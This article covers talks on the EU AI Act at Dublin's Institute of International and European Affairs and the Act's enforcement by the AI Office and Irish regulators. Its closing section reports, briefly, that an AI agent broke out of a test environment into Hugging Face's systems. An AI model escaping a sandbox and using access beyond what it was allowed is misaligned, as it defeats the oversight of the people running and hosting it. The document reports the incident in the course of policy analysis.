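# EU officials and MEPs on the AI Act at the Institute of International and European Affairs

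## The institute, the AI Act and the record of the events

The Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA) is a think tank in Dublin that invites politicians, officials and scholars to speak on European and world affairs. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Since 2021, several of the people who negotiated the Act, or who now apply it, have explained it to the institute's members.

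### The institute

The institute opened in North Great George's Street on 23 April 1991 as the Institute of European Affairs. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Institute of International and European Affairs*, names its founder as Brendan Halligan, a former general secretary of the Irish Labour Party. The member states were then negotiating what became the Maastricht Treaty, and the institute's main concern in its early years was the nature and pace of European integration, according to the IIEA's *Statement of Strategy 2026-2030*. Its range later widened, and by 2015 it had added "International" to its name. People who join as individuals still sign up to its formal objects on the IIEA's *Membership Form for Individuals 2026*, which are to carry out research and to spread knowledge about European and international institutions, especially Ireland's part in them.

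The IIEA is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. It has been on Ireland's public register of lobbying since June 2017, with education as its main activity, according to Lobbying.ie's *Institute of International and European Affairs* (2017). The institute takes no position on the subjects it covers, including the AI Act. The views expressed at its events are the speakers' own, according to its *Governance* page.

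Members' subscriptions brought in €946,000 of the IIEA's €1.83 million income in 2024, a little over half, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs paid €250,000 for a programme on the future of Europe, and the European Commission gave an operating grant of €245,000. The remaining fifth or so includes income from project work for companies, public bodies and foundations. The IIEA spent €1.91 million that year, 77 per cent of it on staff, and ran a deficit of €74,951. The Commission has since declined to renew its grant for 2026. On Think Tanks puts the institute's staff at 29 in 2024 and 21 in 2025.

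The institute's 2024 list of corporate members includes government departments, universities, trade unions, the telecoms and media regulators, Microsoft Ireland and OpenAI. Thirty-six embassies are also members, including those of the United States and China. An audience for a talk on the AI Act can therefore include both companies that the Act regulates and civil servants who have to apply it. Individuals can join for €250 a year, plus a €50 joining fee. The Commission proposed the Act, employs one of the speakers and helped to pay the institute's core costs.

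In its strategy, the IIEA lists among its challenges the perceptions that it is "overly linked to government" and "overly linked to corporate interests". A research agency gathered these perceptions partly from interviews with stakeholders, and nothing in the accounts ties a payment to what any speaker said. Funding is more likely to affect which subjects the institute covers and the titles it gives them. The institute says that its grant-aided and sponsored work is typically based on an agreement about content, and that it must make room for work that doesn't depend on a sponsor.

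The institute listed digital policy among its 16 policy areas in 2024. Joyce O'Connor chaired the programme that year and Seamus Allen was its researcher. Its guests in 2023 included Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who explained what AI is and where it was heading. In 2024 they included Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, who spoke on the contest between the EU, the United States and China to set the rules for technology, and Susie Alegre, who approached AI through human rights law. Apple supported two panels in Brussels and two papers, and Amazon was the partner for a series on the D9+, a group of digitally advanced European states. *The Transition to a New Digital Policy Agenda*, one of the institute's own analyses, describes a Commission that took office at the end of 2024 to enforce the new digital rulebook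 and now also wants to simplify it.

### How its events work

The IIEA held 174 events in 2023 and 158 in 2024. Many are addresses, in which one guest speaks and then takes questions from members. The IIEA's *Individual Membership* page gives the chance to question "world leaders" as a reason to join. Other events are moderated panels or private roundtables. Some are webinars, and since the pandemic many have been hybrid, with some of the audience in the institute's Georgian house and the rest online. The 2024 annual report gives 17,161 registrations and 7,161 attendances, though the director general's statement in the same report puts attendances at over 9,000.

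Some exchanges between guests and members are private. The membership terms apply the Chatham House Rule, under which those present may repeat what they heard but may not identify who said it. The rule can hardly apply to the addresses, which the institute publishes under the speaker's name. The strategy mentions the rule in connection with lunches before events, where officials probably speak more freely than at the lectern.

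The institute runs some events with a co-host. It offers to "devise and deliver" conferences with its corporate members, according to the IIEA's *Become a Member* page, and works with public bodies in much the same way. IDA Ireland, the state agency for attracting foreign investment, organised a panel on the AI Act with the institute in 2023, and one of the agency's senior vice presidents moderated it. Microsoft co-organised a panel announced for September 2026 and provided the room and the person who was to give the welcome. These arrangements do not dictate what panellists say, but they help to explain why both panels focused on business and investment, where another host might have chosen, say, policing or workers' rights.

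The institute posts recordings on YouTube and in its podcast, *IIEA Talks*. It had 661 episodes on one podcast service by December 2025. Six recordings that it released in May and June 2026 ranged from 26 to 65 minutes. The institute had 144,166 views on YouTube in 2024.

### The AI Act in outline

Three institutions made the AI Act. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position, then must agree on a single text. A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators, and shadow rapporteurs do the same work for the other political groups. The AI Act had two lead rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache of Romania and Brando Benifei of Italy.

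The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The negotiators announced a political agreement on 9 December 2023. According to *The AI Act*, a critical article from GIS Reports, concern for Europe's competitiveness "was missing" on that occasion. Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on the harm that a use of AI could do. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them badly in unrelated parts of life. It allows high-risk systems, which are those in regulated products or in listed sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants, only if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. For chatbots there is a lighter duty to make sure users can know that they are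 dealing with a machine, and for spam filters there are no special duties.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, an approach that fits general-purpose AI models badly because they can do many tasks and go into many products. The 2021 proposal had no separate regime for these models, and Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems.

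The Act as first enacted applied in stages:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on firms to see that their staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, including its deadlines, in what became known as the AI Omnibus. By January 2026 the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran was telling clients in its *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026) that it "remains to be seen" whether the high-risk obligations would begin that August.

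### What the record can bear

The first of the five events was Tudorache's 2021 address on regulating AI. The panel with IDA Ireland followed in 2023. In 2024 the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner gave an address on the Act and competitiveness, and in 2025 Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, gave a webinar on enforcement. The fifth event, the Brussels panel with Microsoft, was announced for 30 September 2026.

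The public record of each event begins with an abstract, a short text on the IIEA's site. The abstracts for the three solo talks are between 70 and 80 words long, which is enough to name the subjects but seldom enough to make an argument. According to the abstract for *The AI Act and Europe's Competitiveness*, for instance, Zenner assesses what he considers the good and bad features of the Act, but none of these features is named.

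The abstracts also mix their tenses. On the IIEA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the abstract for the 2023 panel says that the speakers "were drawn" from politics and industry and "will discuss" the new rules. On the *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* page, the abstract for Tudorache's talk says that he "assesses these regulations and discuss" their importance, which looks like an edited sentence that once included "will". The most likely explanation is that staff wrote these texts as invitations and changed the tenses afterwards. If so, an abstract is good evidence of what a speaker had agreed to talk about, but weaker evidence of what the speaker said. The annual reports do not solve this problem. The account of the panel in the IIEA's *Annual Report 2023* establishes the year, but it is almost word for word the abstract in the past tense, so it is not independent evidence of what was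 said.

The abstracts of past events carry no dates, so these often have to be worked out from other sources or details. The 2024 report establishes the year of Zenner's address, though it misnames his employer, the German MEP Axel Voss, as "Alex". Tudorache spoke when the EU's AI rules were "recently published", so his talk came after 21 April 2021, probably not long after. The IIEA's *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act* page lists Sioli as director of the AI Office, a post she took up in mid-2024. The institute's survey of its 2024 digital talks includes Zenner's but not hers, which fits a date in 2025.

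The record of the Brussels panel gives an exact date but no account of the evening. The notice on the IIEA's *Harnessing AI for Growth and Competitiveness* page is written entirely in the future tense and includes the line "further speakers will be announced". It shows that Sioli and others had agreed to appear, but doesn't confirm who attended.

The sources for the speakers' arguments are the recordings, such as the audio of Tudorache's address that the institute put on SoundCloud as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and whatever the speakers said or wrote elsewhere at about the same time. An interview from the same months is good evidence of what Sioli thought about enforcement, but weaker evidence of what she told an Irish audience, since officials adapt their material to their listeners. Audience questions are even harder to recover because none of the five abstracts mentions any.

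Zenner is the only principal speaker who is neither an MEP nor a Commission official. He has run Voss's office and advised him on digital policy since 2017, and he lists the AI Act first among his key files in the slides of a talk on much the same subject as his Dublin address (Zenner, in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*). Voss worked on the Act for the European People's Party, the centre-right group that is the largest in Parliament. MEPs leave much of the detailed drafting to advisers, who meet their counterparts from other groups and from the Council before the politicians do. Introducing one of his talks, the law firm Simmons & Simmons called him "about as close to shaping European AI policy as you can get" (*EU AI Act*, 2024). The firm was being courteous as his host, but his job does give him a view of how the text came about that few outsiders have. He had no vote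 on the Act, and his judgements of it are his own unless Voss or the group has said the same.

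## While the law was being negotiated: Dragoș Tudorache's address and the panel with IDA Ireland

Dragoș Tudorache took part in two IIEA events while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. In 2021 he spoke about AI and power between states. In 2023 he discussed the Act's effect on business with Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. Between the two events, Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, which did not fit Tudorache's account of how the law should work.

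### Tudorache's address

The IIEA introduced Tudorache as chair of Parliament's special committee on AI, which was created in June 2020. It did not call him rapporteur, a post he sought only after the Commission had published its proposal. This omission also suggests that he gave the address in 2021. The IIEA released the audio as a podcast with the same abstract.

According to that abstract, Tudorache spoke about how AI is changing geopolitics, what it can do for the economy and society, and how authoritarian regimes can misuse it. He then assessed the Commission's proposal and argued for shaping the rules early so that AI becomes a force for good worldwide. The abstract doesn't name any regimes or explain how a European law would restrain them.

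He was more explicit in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington in the second half of 2022. He contrasted a model in which governments use AI to control citizens and sort them into categories that suit the state with one that puts the individual's interests first. He argued that because these models compete, democracies have an interest in setting the course of the technology themselves.

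Tudorache did not think the EU could do this alone. As committee chair he said it had to "start promoting our views, values, and rules around the world", according to European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI*, and he saw a stronger digital partnership with the United States as a key part of that. He also hoped for help from the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules to gain access to its market. In 2021 he expected the proposal to greatly influence how other countries regulate AI, as TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for “human-centred” AI* reports, and he wanted unambiguous wording so that the rules would not hold back innovation.

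By the time of the CSIS interview he had become more careful. He said the EU had to look at the Brussels effect "differently" and write a law that its partners could accept. He thought democracies could agree on values and on technical standards, while each kept its own tradition of lawmaking in between. He named Japan, Australia, India and South Korea as countries to bring in after the United States. He therefore wanted the Act's definition of AI to stay close to the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

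### Rules as a form of power

Tudorache's own committee received a study that somewhat weakened his argument. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, which Ulrike Franke wrote in June 2021, treats AI as a matter of power politics and describes the EU as approaching it mainly through regulation. States gain power from AI largely by building and using it, in their armed forces as well as their economies. A law can limit what foreign companies sell in Europe, but it does not give Europe AI systems of its own and has little influence over what other governments do at home.

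The IIEA's *The D9+ and the Future of the Single Market* reports a related doubt at a private roundtable that the institute held with Amazon in October 2023. Speakers credited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, with helping to set global standards, but some questioned whether such influence had brought Europe economic success, especially compared with the United States. A few wanted the EU to pause lawmaking so that it could "catch its breath" and apply what it had already agreed.

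Axel Voss, the German MEP whom Kai Zenner advises, made the same complaint in Parliament's debate on the Act on 13 June 2023. The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023; Irish for "The Artificial Intelligence Act") records the debate. Voss recalled that the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised an "ecosystem of excellence" as well as an "ecosystem of trust". He said that only the trust was left, along with proposals that often came from fear, and asked how Europe was supposed to catch up with the world's leaders that way. Tudorache answered that trust in European products would make them more competitive. That may be true for buyers choosing between similar products, but trust does little for a country that has no comparable product to offer.

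Tudorache also made the contrast with authoritarian states sound sharper than it was. He told the same debate that Europeans wanted no mass surveillance, social scoring or predictive policing, adding, "That's what China does, not us." But his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, said that cameras with biometric recognition had no proven benefit for public safety, and that the words of some European interior ministers, including Italy's, were worrying. The Commission's proposal already contained exceptions for the police, and the final Act lets them use real-time facial recognition in public in a few situations, such as the search for a kidnap victim. Europe therefore differs from China partly in who must authorise such a search, and how narrowly.

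The case for agreeing definitions and standards with allies mostly holds up against these objections, but the larger hope that writing the rules would make the EU a power in AI does not. Tudorache has since moved towards the security side of the subject. Friends of Europe's *What the Chief Says* lists him as diplomatic adviser to Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, with responsibility for economic security and technological sovereignty.

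### How the draft changed

Two days after the Commission published its proposal to regulate uses of AI, Sioli (2021) explained the Commission's reasons in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for a Brussels webinar. AI systems can be opaque, complex, autonomous and unpredictable, and they depend on data. These features create risks to safety and fundamental rights and make existing law hard to enforce. Companies face legal uncertainty, the public is mistrustful, and national rules may diverge. On 4 May she presented the proposal to more than 200 people on both sides of the Atlantic. Her co-host David Edelman, a professor at MIT, told them that AI was still in its "pilot episode", according to the EEAS's *EU-U.S. in the 'Pilot Episode’ of AI* (2021).

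Yordanka Ivanova, a legal officer in the Commission's AI policy unit, helped draft the text. She explained the thinking behind the proposal and the debates about it to IIEA members in an undated address during the negotiations, according to the IIEA's *The Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Tudorache still held to the use-based logic in the second half of 2022. He told CSIS that between 80 and 90 per cent of AI would not be regulated at all. A company that wrote general-purpose code, without giving it a task or putting it on the market, would be "regulation free". Responsibility would pass to whoever trained the code on data and gave it a risky purpose, a step he called a "significant change". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a company that adapts general image-recognition software to look for rust on machine parts, and assumed that this company would be the one regulated.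 Tudorache replied that none of the companies involved would be, because rusty parts do not affect anyone's personal interests. He was trying to write an exemption for such industrial AI into the text.

This scheme works if the original software does little until somebody adapts it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did a great deal without being adapted, for millions of people and with no single purpose. Businesses that built products on such a model also depended on its developer's earlier decisions about data and safety, which they often could not check. In the June 2023 debate Tudorache admitted that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". The European Parliament now wanted developers of foundation models, the large models behind such products, to take care over the content their models generate and to be open about copyrighted material in their training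 data. Tudorache justified this by saying that smaller companies and individual users had to be able to rely on these models being safe. Parliament's position placed part of the responsibility on the original developer, whom he had earlier wanted to leave alone.

Parliament worked through some 3,300 amendments, by the count of Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission. These were among the main changes:

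| Subject | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Broad; some critics thought it covered software in general | Aligned with the OECD's |
| Foundation models | No separate rules | Duties on safety, generated content and copyright |
| Facial recognition in public places | Restricted, with exceptions for police | Banned for surveillance |
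| Predictive policing | Not banned | Banned |
| Organisations using high-risk systems | No duty to assess effects on rights | Must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Sandboxes, where firms test AI with a regulator | Included, but "a bit of an afterthought" to Tudorache | A strong network of them |

Benifei listed further additions, including a right to an explanation and a duty to discuss workplace AI with trade unions before introducing it. He also mentioned new bans on the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the web and on emotion recognition in some settings.

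The member states had settled their position in December 2022, before most of these events. The institutions had held four rounds of talks by 7 November 2023, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. The deal announced on 9 December was reached late the night before, after a 36-hour negotiation, according to EUI's *Innovate or regulate* (2024). It kept the rules for models and narrowed the ban on predictive policing to predictions based only on a person's profile or character traits.

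### The panel with IDA Ireland

The panel "Artificial Intelligence: The Emerging Regulatory Regime" took place in the last months of these talks. AI Ireland's *Mark Kelly Explores EU AI Act and Job Growth* (2023), posted on 11 December, describes the panel as a recent event and the Act as "impending". The final round of talks took up much of the week before the post, so the panel probably took place before that round.

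The post also shows that the event had two parts. Tudorache and Sioli first gave an update on the Act and its likely effect on business, innovation and investment. Four people from industry then held a discussion, with James Farrell of IDA Ireland as moderator. The IIEA lists them as follows:

- Noelle Doody, managing director for applied intelligence at the consultancy Accenture
- Aoife Sexton, chief privacy officer at the data company Truata and chair of the Open Data Governance Board
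- Bronagh Riordan, head of data and analytics at the retailer Primark, who also chaired the industry steering board of CeADAR, Ireland's centre for applied AI
- Mark Kelly, founder of AI Ireland, which promotes the use of AI, and chief customer officer at Alldus International

The institute had also promised speakers from academia, and Riordan's role at CeADAR was the closest match. The list includes no trade unionist and nobody from a civil liberties group. The institute covered rights and work at other events. In September 2023 Michael O'Flaherty, director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, spoke there about protecting human rights in the digital age, including in relation to AI, according to the IIEA. Deirdre Clune, an Irish MEP from Voss's group who worked on the Act, joined the webinar described in the IIEA's *Digitalisation and the Future of Work in Europe*. Eurofound's *Webinar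 on Digitalisation and the Future of Work in Europe* (2023) dates it to 7 June, a week before Parliament's vote. In the EPP Group's *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Clune later ranked the Act among the most significant laws of that Parliament's five-year term.

The institute had set the panel three questions: the strengths and weaknesses of the Act, how firms could comply at a reasonable cost, and what AI meant for Ireland's appeal to foreign investors. AI Ireland instead reported that the panellists discussed the digital education of Irish citizens, the support the AI industry needs and how AI could create jobs, and that they agreed AI would last only if people trusted it. Kelly took part and had an interest in wider use of AI, and his company's post also advertises its book, so a disagreement on the panel might well have gone unreported.

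Tudorache had already told CSIS his views on the cost of compliance. He favoured self-assessment, in which a company checks its own product against the rules, because hiring an outside body is an extra burden. Other MEPs wanted outside checks as a better guarantee. Their argument has some force if trust is the aim, since a company has a reason to pass its own product. The final Act mostly follows Tudorache's position and allows self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses on its list.

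Tudorache put even more weight on sandboxes. A firm with software for judging credit risk, for example, could bring it to the regulator to find out whether it counted as high-risk and, if it did, adapt it before selling it. A firm in a high-risk sector might also learn that its product needed less paperwork than it had feared. Regulators would pass on what they learned to the people who revise the rules. He wanted sandboxes in regions and cities as well as capitals, so that a young engineer could use one as easily as a large company.

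Voss thought small companies needed more than this, and asked the European Parliament for further exemptions for them and for technical standards to arrive in time. Firms use these standards to work out what a general legal duty means for a particular product. The standards ran late, and the delay became one of the Commission's reasons for proposing in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

### Ireland's stake

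Foreign companies that were clients of IDA Ireland employed 300,583 people in the country in 2023, and the agency won 248 investments that year, according to its annual report. That July, the government told the Oireachtas (2023) that the agency was promoting AI to its clients but had no specific role in judging whether AI systems were trustworthy. The agency also helped clients prepare for the AI Act by running a briefing for industry with the ADAPT Centre (2023), an Irish research centre, on 13 October.

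The government supported the Act and worked for a quick agreement. In November 2023 it told the Oireachtas that the law should be flexible, fit for purpose and centred on the individual's rights and safety. It also said that the Act would regulate the use of AI and not the technology, although the European Parliament had voted five months earlier to put duties on the models themselves. Dara Calleary, the minister responsible for digital regulation, said more bluntly at an IIEA panel on 23 November that Ireland wanted proportionate rules that did not harm innovation or competitiveness, and that this would be a core message to the next Commission. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland could be ‘bridge’ on digital regulation* (2023) reports that the legal and business audience at a Dublin conference that month heard that Ireland could act as a gateway between the EU and the United States.

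Tudorache's views on enforcement did not match Ireland's interests. In a February 2023 speech, *The Future of Technology Regulation*, a minister at the Department of Enterprise promised to defend the "country of origin" principle, under which a company answers mainly to the regulator of the state where it is based. Many American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority often takes the lead under the GDPR. The minister presented this as a success, saying that the authority had imposed two-thirds of the fines issued across Europe in 2022, worth more than €1 billion.

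Tudorache had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the GDPR. He told CSIS that companies had met different interpretations of the same law in different countries, and that 27 governments could not each hope to recruit enough AI experts. He proposed a central European body, with companies and users represented alongside the member states, to ensure that the AI Act was interpreted the same way everywhere. He titled a December 2022 talk at the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich "Governance: the Key to Success in Regulating AI".

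The final Act gave Tudorache part of what he wanted by splitting enforcement between national authorities and the Commission. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, even when the developer has its European headquarters in Dublin.

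## Lucilla Sioli on enforcing the Act, 2025

By early 2025 Lucilla Sioli was in charge of enforcing the law she had presented as a proposal in 2021. The IIEA released her webinar, "Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act", as a podcast on 28 February 2025, less than four weeks after the Act's first bans began to apply. The webinar may have taken place that day or earlier.

Enforcement was still mostly at the planning stage. Companies already had to obey the Act's bans, but member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the regulators who would enforce the bans, and the rules on fines took effect only on that day. The AI Office was also new. When the Commission announced on 29 May 2024 that Sioli would lead it, around 80 of its 140 planned posts were still empty, according to the University of Lapland's *The AI Act and the Future of European Digital Competitiveness*.

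### What Sioli spoke about

According to the IIEA's abstract, Sioli explored how the enforcement framework would work in practice and paid particular attention to how the AI Office could help regulators in different sectors and member states cooperate coherently. The abstract does not mention what difficulties she expected or how she proposed to deal with them.

Sioli (2024) had already touched on the second subject in *View of AI from the European Commission*, the abstract of a talk to machine-learning researchers, which gave the AI Office a key role in supporting the bodies that govern AI in the member states. She explained why this mattered to her in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), an interview from that August. She said the alternative to the AI Act might have been 27 AI Acts, and she blamed Europe's delay in AI more on its fragmented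 markets than on regulation. If she is right, uneven enforcement would do real damage, because member states that interpret the Act differently could divide the market much as separate national laws would.

On 19 February 2025, nine days before the podcast came out, Sioli said that the Act would be part of a "fitness check" of the EU's digital laws. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU AI Act to be reviewed but no major changes expected*, that the aim was to simplify some aspects for small and medium-sized firms, with no major review. Bertuzzi did not name the venue. It may have been the webinar, but only the closeness of the dates connects the two.

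Her forecast no longer held by August, when she told CSIS that the Commission was considering whether to postpone the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards might not be ready in time. The AI Omnibus has since moved those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). The delay applies to companies of every size, so it goes well beyond simplification for small ones.

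### Who enforces the Act

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a paper for the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement as a hybrid because it is split between national authorities and the AI Office.

Each member state needs two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Some countries may have a separate regulator oversee banks or the police.

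Three other bodies advise these enforcers. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and shares expertise between them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and helps national authorities on request. The advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics.

None of these bodies can force a national regulator to change a decision. Marcelin contrasts this with the GDPR, under which data protection authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases, and reports researchers' concern that the AI Act's largely decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement. The European Commission describes the AI Office's task as "contributing to the coherent application" of the Act, which in practice means guidelines, codes of practice and meetings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience of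 market surveillance and the bans at the AI Board's tenth meeting, which Ireland chaired on 18 November 2026.

Such exchanges are useful only if there are regulators to take part. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered eight of the 27 member states. A company in one of the other 19 with a question about its product, or a regulator elsewhere, might not have known whom to contact there.

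Article 99 of the Act limits the fines that national authorities can impose. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving regulators false or misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

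Companies could easily misjudge their exposure under the Act. Full enforcement for high-risk systems did not begin in August 2026, although Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026*, told readers it had. The €35 million in the headline is the maximum fine for breaking the Act's bans.

### A recruitment tool in Ireland and Germany

Suppose that a Dublin company builds software for ranking job applicants on top of an American developer's general-purpose model, and sells it to employers in Ireland and Germany. The software counts as high-risk, and the company would normally assess it itself before selling it. Responsibility then divides as follows:

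| What is at issue | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data | AI Office | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| The ban on inferring emotions at work, if the tool does this in video interviews | Irish and German authorities | Since February 2025 |
| Telling applicants that the chatbot interviewing them is a machine | Irish and German authorities | Since August 2026 |
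| Risk management, data quality and human oversight in the ranking | Irish and German authorities | From December 2027 |

Each country's authority supervises its own market. If the German authority found that the tool marked down older applicants, it could order the company to correct the fault or withdraw the product from Germany. It would have to inform the Commission and the other member states, and if the Irish authority objected, the Commission would decide whether the German measure was justified. This procedure can settle a dispute only after a regulator has acted, so it doesn't help when a regulator fails to investigate.

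A fault in the underlying model is harder to deal with. The Dublin company did not train the model and depends on its developer's documentation. The Irish and German authorities can examine the tool but can't enforce the rules on the model, though they may ask the AI Office to help them get information about it. The company can also complain to the AI Office through a channel for businesses that build on other firms' models, which the European Commission lists in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But unless the model counts as a systemic risk, the Act does not oblige its developer to look for or remove a bias against older applicants, so that work falls to the Dublin company, which has less access to the cause than the developer does.

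The division changes if the American developer sells its own recruitment tool. The AI Office enforces the bans and the transparency rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Two similar products used by the same manager could therefore fall under different regulators, one in Dublin and one in Brussels.

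The largest gap for now is the delay before the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. Until December 2027, an applicant rejected by the tool can rely on the bans, the transparency rules and older laws on data protection and equality, but not on those requirements. Even after that, the requirements generally won't apply to a tool already on sale by then until its maker significantly changes the design. Sioli pointed out to CSIS that developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until the summer of 2027 to comply.

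Some buyers will have duties too. A public hospital that wants to recruit with the tool will have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The AI Office has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk.

### Ireland's own AI Office

Ireland chose to divide enforcement among existing regulators, with a central body to coordinate them. It gave legal effect to its choice of authorities on 29 July 2025, four days before the EU deadline, according to Lynch and Davis's briefing for the Irish parliament, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The duties on companies were already law in Ireland, because an EU regulation applies directly. But Ireland still lacked the means to enforce them, including penalties and a system for deciding cases.

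The government published a bill to provide this on 19 June 2026, and the Dáil, the lower house, was due to debate it five days later. A parliamentary committee had held hearings on an earlier outline but had not yet published its report when Lynch and Davis were writing. The president signed the bill on 21 July, less than two weeks before the AI Office in Brussels gained its own powers. Irish regulators can now issue notices asking a company to comply, then prohibit or seize a product, and finally seek fines or prosecution, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). More legislation was to follow in the autumn, partly because of the AI Omnibus.

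The new central body is Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, where he was responsible for education, innovation and AI. Its seven-member board, led by former senior civil servant Mary Doyle, includes two people who hold senior AI posts in companies, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). The office is the single point of contact for the Commission, the regulators and the public. It also gives regulators access to technical experts and supports joint investigations.

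Ireland has 15 national competent authorities to coordinate under the Act, according to The Irish Times (2026). The argument for this arrangement is that a financial regulator already understands lending and a health regulator already understands medical devices, so neither has to learn the sector before it can judge the software. The drawback is that the problem Sioli addressed at the IIEA, getting regulators in different sectors to act alike, now exists within one small country as well as among the 27 member states.

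The Irish office must also "drive AI innovation and adoption". Sioli told CSIS that her own office had a similar role, with three or four of its six units working on developing AI and funding research, and she called innovation and trust "two sides of the same coin". An office with both jobs hears early about problems the rules cause, but it may be slow to punish an industry it is trying to build up. That danger is smaller in Dublin, where the established regulators investigate, than in Brussels, where one director is responsible for both jobs.

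### The AI Office's powers and staff

For a year after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office had to rely on goodwill. Its main instrument was a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that sets out how developers can comply. Sioli, who compared the code to a checklist, told CSIS that companies that did not sign still had to obey the Act and should expect more questions about how they were doing so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

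Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, and that the industry expected it to begin with safety and security. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, and in Mätzler's experience the Office's supervision had been "very cooperative" until then (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

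A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more for the new enforcement tasks, if the EU's 2027 budget allows, which could bring the two teams to about 110. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

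The office has also sought outside help. In *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, the abstract of a July 2025 talk, Sioli mentions a tender to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, and a network of evaluators. Outsiders can test a model, but the Commission's own staff must still decide whether to act on the results and defend that decision against a large company's lawyers.

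### Complaints about the pace

The criticism peaked after an incident in July 2026, days before the new powers began. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had answered with "silence". Brando Benifei, Tudorache's former co-rapporteur, said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

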